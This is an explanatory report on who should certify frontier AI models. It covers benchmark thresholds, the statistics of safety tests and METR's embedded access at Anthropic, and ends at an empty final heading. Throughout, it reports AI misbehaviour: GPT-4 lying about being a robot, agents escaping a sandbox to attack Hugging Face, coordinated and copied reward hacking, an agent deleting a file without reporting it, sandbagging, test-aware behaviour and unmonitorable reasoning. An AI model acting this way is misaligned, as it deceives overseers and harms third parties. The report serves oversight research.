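# Who should certify that an AI model meets safety benchmarks

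## What it means to certify a model, and who could do it

A small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. To certify such a model, a recognised body would formally state that the model meets a safety standard. As of December 2026, developers still make most of these judgements themselves. A developer publishes a safety framework, which is a set of rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. It then tests its own models, decides whether a result crosses one of the thresholds it set, and decides how to respond.

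METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI systems, proposed the idea of safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to adopt such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

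Most newer proposals add an outside party. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In early December six developers agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

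Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons not to leave safety checks to developers. A company cannot foresee everything that may go wrong with its systems once other people use them, and a company in a hurry to release has a motive to narrow its safety team's work or rush the team's approval. They argue that publishing more information would only partly help, because many of the important details are rightly secret and take an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or sell outside checks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they can point to government testers in Britain and the United States, who found safety problems in models before release that the developers then fixed. They also concede that if only some developers submit to checks, only the careful ones will pay for them.

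### Evaluation, audit, certification and inspection

These four words describe different work, though people in AI policy often use them as synonyms. The difference is easiest to see in a single example, in which a developer announces that its new model gives no significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

An evaluation measures something about the model. In an uplift trial, a common design, one group of novices attempts a set of biology tasks with the model and a similar group attempts them without it. The uplift is the difference in their performance. Anthropic ran such trials on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how it scored on a public set of biology questions. Anyone with the skill and access can evaluate a model, including the developer. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) state in *ABC's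 of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, that testing does not include any formal statement that the product has passed, though somebody else may use the result to make one.

In an audit, the auditor examines evidence to check a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. An auditor checking the biology claim might never run a trial, but she would ask for the protocol and the raw results. She would find out whether the developer tested the version it later released, whether it dropped a trial that went badly, and whether the safeguards in its report are switched on. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company for this reason, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A model can do harm inside the company that built it before any customer uses it.

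Certification is the formal statement that a model meets the standard. A recognised body compares the trial results and the audit report with the standard, then issues or refuses a certificate. In the international vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps explain, only a third party can certify. When the manufacturer makes the statement, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, even if outside laboratories did some of the testing. The safety reports that developers publish with their models are closer to these declarations than to certificates. According to Carnahan and Phelps, declarations generally suit products where a failure would do little damage, where penalties deter cheating, or where someone can take a bad product off the market. A biological attack would do serious damage, and once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone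 can copy them and nobody can recall them.

In arms control, inspection means the examination of sites, records or systems by people with a legal or treaty right to enter. This definition is more useful for AI than the broader industrial one, which covers examining anything from buildings to food. An inspector does not need the developer's agreement, unlike an auditor, who works within a contract the developer signed. Inspectors who doubted the biology claim could go to the developer's offices or data centre and retrieve the test records. They might also find a version of the model that the developer had never mentioned.

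### What a certificate needs

Certification requires a standard, a test, a body with the authority to administer the test, and a consequence for failing. For frontier models, the first problem is the standard.

In international usage, a standard is a document that a recognised body has approved after reaching consensus. Developers' thresholds don't meet that definition, because each company writes its own. METR compared these thresholds as they stood in December 2025, and those for biological weapons differ in ways that could change whether a model passes.

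| Developer and threshold | Whom the model would have to help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
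| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people of medium skill | Develop and deliver a novel threat (experts) or a known one (medium skill) | Not stated |

The last column matters most because the result can depend on the baseline. Suppose a new model gives a novice a good deal of help, but no more than the chatbots already on the market. The model may cross OpenAI's threshold, because the help is large compared with the tools of 2021. But it adds almost nothing to what today's tools provide, so a developer whose threshold names no baseline could truthfully say that the model gives no significant help. A certifier would have to choose one baseline before testing anything.

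The law does not yet settle how strict a developer's safety thresholds must be. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define their own measurable risk tiers. An auditor working from either text can catch a developer that breaks its own rules, but would need a common standard to judge whether those rules were strict enough.

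A standard also has to cover the relevant risks. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether the pot is safe, because the heating element may be the dangerous part. A biology standard consisting of written exam questions would have the same defect if the danger came from a model's ability to operate laboratory software.

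Certifying a model requires a test method as well as a threshold. Carnahan and Phelps describe a standard for water pipes that gives both the pressure a pipe must withstand and the method for testing whether it does. Most developers' thresholds include neither a number nor a test method. METR found that only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

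Other industries have ways of deciding who may apply a standard. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, recognises private laboratories to certify products used at work, and audits the laboratories afterwards. Frontier AI had no equivalent in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

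Certification needs enforcement, because otherwise a failed test only provides information. In the United States, children's products must pass independent testing, which is backed by fines, criminal penalties, import checks and recalls. A certificate must also be able to lapse. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

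### Five questions for any certifier

A certifier's independence depends on who appoints it and who pays it. A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that depends on the fee has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable verdict, and impose a waiting period on people who move between the industry and its auditors. Developers can also reasonably hire outsiders for work that is not oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes some third-party work as a way to extend a developer's own capacity in specialised fields or busy periods, and says that such work is less about evaluating safety claims.

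Expertise is the second test. To judge the biology claim, a certifier needs people who understand pathogens, can draw out everything a model can do, and can tell whether its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. Few organisations employ people with all of these skills, and many who have them have worked for a developer or may want to. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work.

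Most outside assessments of frontier models rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Deeper access usually comes through a private contract that lets the developer influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes. Deeper access therefore tends to come with less independence. Even an unpaid assessor has a reason to keep the developer happy if they hope to assess the next model.

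A certifier has legitimacy if others have good reason to accept its verdict. Even highly capable and honest researchers may have no standing to tell the public, a rival company or a foreign government what level of risk is tolerable. Governments have partly solved this problem in ordinary trade through World Trade Organization rules, which encourage members to accept each other's test results when they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. This requires procedures that countries can compare.

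The fifth question is what power the certifier has after a bad result. It might be able to stop a release or impose a fine, or it might only be able to publish its findings or write privately to the company's board. A certifier with little power can still be useful if it is strong on everything else, but it depends on customers and insurers to act on what it finds.

### The candidates

Developers could certify their own models, to which they have the best access, but they also have the worst conflict of interest. Alignment nonprofits, of which METR is the leading example, evaluate models and review developers' safety claims without charging them. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models with public money. The European Commission enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers could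 also hire commercial or nonprofit auditors, who would work much as accountants do. Independent verification organisations would also be private, but a government would license them to judge whether a developer's controls are adequate. An international inspectorate, which does not exist today, would check compliance with a treaty.

One of these bodies could design the test, another could run it, and a third could decide how the result affects the model's release. Much of the disagreement over who should certify AI is about that last job, which requires authority as much as technical skill.

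### What ARC, MIRI and METR do today

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both alignment organisations, often come up as possible certifiers, but neither tests models as a service.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still associated with model evaluation because its evaluation team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. That team left at the end of the same year to become METR, and ARC now directs visitors looking for it to METR's website. ARC itself does theoretical research. It is looking for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations instead of from observing its answers. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back to lead the organisation and wrote that success would let researchers predict when a model's good behaviour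 will break down, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Such a method would be very useful to a certifier. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

MIRI spent most of its twenty-odd years on alignment research, but announced in 2024 that it no longer expected such work to succeed in time. It now tries to persuade policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out an agreement that MIRI's technical governance team drafted to bring about such a halt. MIRI would be an odd choice to run safety tests, because a paper summarised on its *Research* page argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on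 what a model can do, and that nobody should rely on them as the main way of keeping AI safe.

That leaves METR, the only one of the three that evaluates frontier models. METR is funded by donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies. It takes no money from the companies themselves, though they give it a large amount of free model access. It also receives support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office, so it already works for two of the other candidates. In 2024 METR wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

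## What a passed safety test does and does not show

Even with the access that METR lacked when it tested GPT-4, an evaluator would still have to infer from test results how the model will behave once people use it. This takes six steps: choosing a harm to test for, building tasks that stand in for it, getting the model's best performance on them, scoring the results, setting a passing score, and predicting from the model's score how it will behave in use. A mistake at any step can lead to a dangerous model being certified.

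### From the harm to the score

Developers and outside testers do not always test for the same harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models the company released in November, tracks dangerous capabilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a startup's public record of safety tests, covers four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Only the chemical and biological risks are on both lists. A certificate based on OpenAI's three categories would not cover a model's ability to manipulate people.

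Evaluators cannot let a model help with a real biological attack to find out whether it could, so they build substitute tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. These flaws let an agent score highly without doing the work. NIST has found agents solving tasks with information they would not have had in the situation the test was meant to imitate. In a test of dangerous capability, this kind of cheating produces a false alarm, while a broken tool or an unclear instruction can make a capable model fail and look harmless.

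A poorly contained test can also cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Next, the evaluator has to find the most the model can do, since a determined attacker may spend months finding the right prompts and tools. A model that refuses to answer reveals little about its abilities, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned to tests with the models' cyber safeguards off in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI warned that the results therefore do not describe the product that the public uses. A certifier needs to test both what the model can do and what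 its safeguards let through.

Success on a task proves that the model can do it, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. The evaluator may lack the skill to bring out the ability, or the model may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a good reason to take seriously MIRI's view that evaluations cannot put an upper limit on what a model can do.

Scoring is hard because agents produce long records of their work, and evaluators often use another AI model to read them. AISI built a monitor of this kind to detect cheating and checked it against examples that people had identified. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted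 loopholes, but an agent may find others.

### Where to put the pass line

Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, or cheating on a task to satisfy an automatic check, shows how much a passing result depends on where the pass line is set. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats each variant five times. Faisal describes one example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

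The table applies three possible pass lines to six of the 20 models. The lines are illustrations, and Gray Swan does not set one.

| Model | Cheating rate | At most 1% | At most 5% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
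| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

With a 5% limit, only OpenAI and Anthropic would have models certified. Google would join them at 10%, and at 20% all of its Gemini 4 models would pass, along with at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The test results give no reason to choose one of these limits over another. The right limit depends on how much harm a failure does and how much of that harm the public should have to accept.

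The certifier also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% as well, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. It passes a 5% threshold if the certifier uses the central estimate, but fails if the whole interval must be below the threshold. The stricter rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could then pay for more runs to narrow the interval.

### What 300 clean runs allow

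Even if a certifier allows no failures and a model completes 300 runs without one, the model's true failure rate could still be well above zero.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

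If a model passes all 300 runs of a safety test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails once in every hundred uses has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs, and it would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the certifier would need three million runs without a failure. That might be possible for an automated test, but nobody could run an uplift trial, which requires groups of human novices, on anything like that scale. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

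Repeating a scenario also adds less than testing a new one. Suppose a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario. Running 25 scenarios five times each would then produce 125 runs but only 25 independent results, so the bound would be about 12%, compared with 2.4% for 125 independent runs.

A developer can also get a clean record by testing enough versions of a model. If it tested twenty, each with a true failure rate of 1%, it could expect about one of them to complete 300 runs without a failure. It could then submit that version without disclosing the other nineteen. A certifier can't catch this from the submitted result alone and would need to ask for every trial.

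People who want to get round a safeguard can also keep trying. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra has a 2.9% chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better, since they can learn from each refusal. A low failure rate per attempt is therefore much less reassuring for deliberate misuse than for accidents.

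### When tests do not resemble use

This arithmetic assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, but there is now a good deal of evidence that they often are not.

A passed test may not show how a model will behave in use, partly because the model may recognise the test and behave differently, an ability called evaluation awareness. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test and badly at other times, three million clean test runs would not rule out even a high failure rate in use.

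Models also respond to who is using them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this in *user awareness in frontier models*, which the research lab Transluce published in August 2026. They gave Claude models 280 user identities, 70 each of well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the American public. Each identity appeared in an email address, a folder name and a memory file, as it might in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

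The tasks had nothing to do with the user. The model predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard exam questions, graded other answers, and responded to nearly harmful requests. Each identity got the same items, about 100 per task, and the researchers compared its average with the general public's.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chances on hard questions fell by 1.5 points, and the grades it gave fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. The effects were much larger for some people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, this confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the distribution for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her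 borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious and gave substantive help 13 points less often.

Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but produced eight of the ten largest effects. A follow-up test tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. It lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

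None of these shifts is dangerous in itself. Claude refused requests from well-known people in AI about as often as requests from anyone else, and much of the study covers models' predictions of their own behaviour, which may differ from what they do. A pilot found no effect on a more clear-cut task, judging whether an agent had cheated. But many safety tests use invented people and companies, and Zhong and colleagues warn that such tests may miss behaviour that depends on a real, important user.

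Models may also recognise the certifiers themselves. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the second-largest effect came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The same invented person ranked only 37th on Claude, so this evidence is limited, but a certifier would still be wise not to test under its own name.

Evaluators have relied on models' written reasoning to catch this behaviour, but that is getting harder. In the comparison of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning records and the possibility of a test in 7.7%. For the latest GPT and Claude models, both figures were below 3%, although their behaviour still changed with the user. AISI likewise found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

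### Training to the test

A developer can make a test unrepresentative by training the model to pass it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic, mainly with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The test used fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases.

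They then generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation. Examples of good behaviour alone cut the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%.

A certifier who saw only this test would have recorded a twentyfold improvement. Automated audits covering other kinds of situations showed no such gain. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". They saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released, which had trained on dilemmas like these. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

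The failure is an old one in machine learning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there.

But training can also improve behaviour more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but they reduced misbehaviour on it as much as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times the size, and the model trained on them also did better on the audits. So a good score is not a sign that the developer has gamed the test. To interpret the score, the certifier needs to know what the model trained on, which only the developer can disclose.

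### Teams of agents and unreleased models

Testing agents one at a time may miss what they do together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and the rate was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that deploys agents in teams could therefore see far more cheating than it would expect from a solo test.

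Tests just before release also come too late to prevent some harms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model might escape its developer's control, or corrupt the model that will replace it, while the developer is still using it internally. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's, so it has a stake in this argument. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, because by Apollo's account the problem arose well before outsiders usually test a model.

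### Held-out tests and safety cases

One partial remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the developer has not seen. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from memorising the answers but not from being trained to the test. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour to 1% by training on dilemmas that resembled the ones in their test, and a developer who knew the general form of a secret test could do the same. A certifier would have to keep inventing new kinds of test as well as new questions.

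Keeping a test secret is also hard. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives the questions the first time an evaluator asks them. This problem would be worse for rival states testing each other's models, and some proposals for such tests rely on secure hardware. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the test for design flaws. And a model may recognise a secret test as easily as a public one if the test's simulated tools or data look unrealistic.

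A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers already write them in industries such as nuclear power. A developer claiming that its model gives no significant help with biological weapons might argue that novices do little better with the model than without it, even when its safeguards are off. If trials show otherwise, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, that its monitors catch people who keep trying, and that nobody can steal the model's weights.

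In such a case, 300 clean runs would support only the claim about safeguards. The developer would also have to explain why the test requests resemble those of a real attacker, and a reviewer could challenge that explanation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach to the risk that models will covertly work against their developers. Outside evaluators would try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims and publish what they found.

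But the developer usually writes the safety case and can leave out whatever weakens it. Much of the evidence will come from the kinds of tests described above. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the evidence has to come before anyone can verify it.

Several weak safeguards can also look stronger on paper than they are. If the model's refusals and the monitor each miss 1% of dangerous requests, only one request in 10,000 gets past both, provided that they fail independently. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the monitor, so the true rate could be higher. To catch mistakes such as wrongly assuming independence, a reviewer must understand both systems and have no reason to overlook the problem.

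## Alignment nonprofits as evaluators: from ARC's first tests to METR inside Anthropic

Among the nonprofits, METR has come closest to reviewing a developer's safety case. Its staff started by testing early versions of GPT-4, and six of them now work inside Anthropic with much the same access as the company's own risk team. Its recent findings have been critical, but it cannot stop a release and sees only what a developer agrees to show it.

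### ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude

In early 2023 ARC's evaluation team tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help. The researchers connected it to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They assessed whether this agent, starting with a little money and a rented server, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down. They also tested individual tasks, such as writing a phishing message to a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight.

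ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it tested could not do the whole job. This was weak evidence about the model OpenAI later released, because ARC had tested earlier versions and could not fine-tune them. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a task, can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* quotes a warning given with the results that nobody could reliably judge the released model's risky abilities until ARC had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning.

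The evaluation team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and took the name METR that December. In 2024, METR said it had not audited anyone and described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. The companies had given it some non-public access and free computing credits. METR wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access, and was still talking to companies about what those arrangements might look like.

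### From testing models to reviewing arguments

By October 2025 METR was doing something closer to an audit. Anthropic had written a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, including the model secretly weakening safety research, poisoning its successor's training data or copying itself out of the company. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

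METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that METR saw much more than ARC had in 2023. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team that looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, and samples of data from its alignment tests. It also shared the evidence it had used to determine that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds for autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions that the argument depended on, then followed up in writing and in interviews. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

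METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might still pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without writing it down where a monitor could read it, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR considered this unlikely in a model of such limited ability.

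Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic had cut from the published version. METR found the cuts small and reasonable. They mostly removed details of how Anthropic trains its models and how one generation differs from the next, which could help competitors. Some of these details did affect METR's conclusions, and at METR's suggestion Anthropic added a partial account of them to the public report.

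An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions, which improved its report but also made the published review milder. The public knows about the difference only because METR mentioned it in a footnote.

METR handled this differently the following May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And its argument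 did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one of the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the first. Publishing a review of the original is good practice for any certifier, because if a developer can correct its safety case before anyone publishes a criticism, outsiders never learn how good its unaided judgement was.

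METR had more material for this review than the public did. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had an earlier Anthropic report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### How much depends on access

METR's other work in 2026 shows how much its confidence depends on the access and information a developer provides. In June it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release, with ordinary programming access to the model and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find the limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model it had tested had solved, and that the tasks did not establish an upper limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully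 and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

That verdict is much less reassuring than it was in 2025. Anthropic's case for Opus 4 rested partly on the claim that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. Less than a year later, METR was discussing projects that take several weeks, and its hardest tasks could no longer measure the limits of the model it was evaluating.

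Developers have sometimes given evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Evaluators have also tested the companies' internal defences. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*, and in October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found weaknesses that the testers describe as novel. These weaknesses were in the companies' controls, so a certifier who tested only the finished model would have missed them. Apollo Research makes the same point in its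 case for embedded evaluators, arguing that many risks depend as much on a developer's procedures and monitoring as on the model itself.

### The terms of METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors bank regulators place inside large banks, and he committed Anthropic to the proposal even if other developers did not follow. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

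Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reason. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information would help malicious people or competitors, so it will show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

The most detailed account of the terms is a Japanese article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can watch a model in training and see how the safeguards work in practice. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

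The team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or information about the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic excludes the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak it by accident, and because it rarely matters to a risk assessment. If it does matter, someone at Anthropic can approve an exception. The six team members also have to keep their work separate from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

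The concern about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and METR's security now matters to all of them.

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the third.

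| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Rules on publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow study | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | No approval needed. Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories, and the evaluator can say publicly whether they were justified |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | Much the same as tier 2 |

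Anthropic can't veto a METR report, but it can remove information in the agreed categories, such as directly reproduced confidential intellectual property. It also makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR can still say how much access it had.

Suppose METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed a large share of some dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic ruled that the figure was confidential. METR could still publish its conclusion and say that it disagreed with the redaction, but readers could not check METR's interpretation of the figure. This arrangement helps prevent a developer from hiding bad results, though it does much less to settle a dispute between METR and Anthropic over what the figure means.

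METR pays its own staff. Anthropic provides the equipment and workspace, and has given METR free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as an evaluator in September, although Anthropic thinks the money should come from a shared fund or from government. Neither source exists yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives 15 December as Anthropic's target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

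METR isn't expert in every danger, so for biological and chemical weapons Anthropic uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Their terms are older and more restrictive, and allowed Anthropic to block or redact SecureBio's pilot review. SecureBio received the unredacted report with 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe was very small but not negligible for known weapons, and low but quite uncertain for new ones.

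### The October 2026 review

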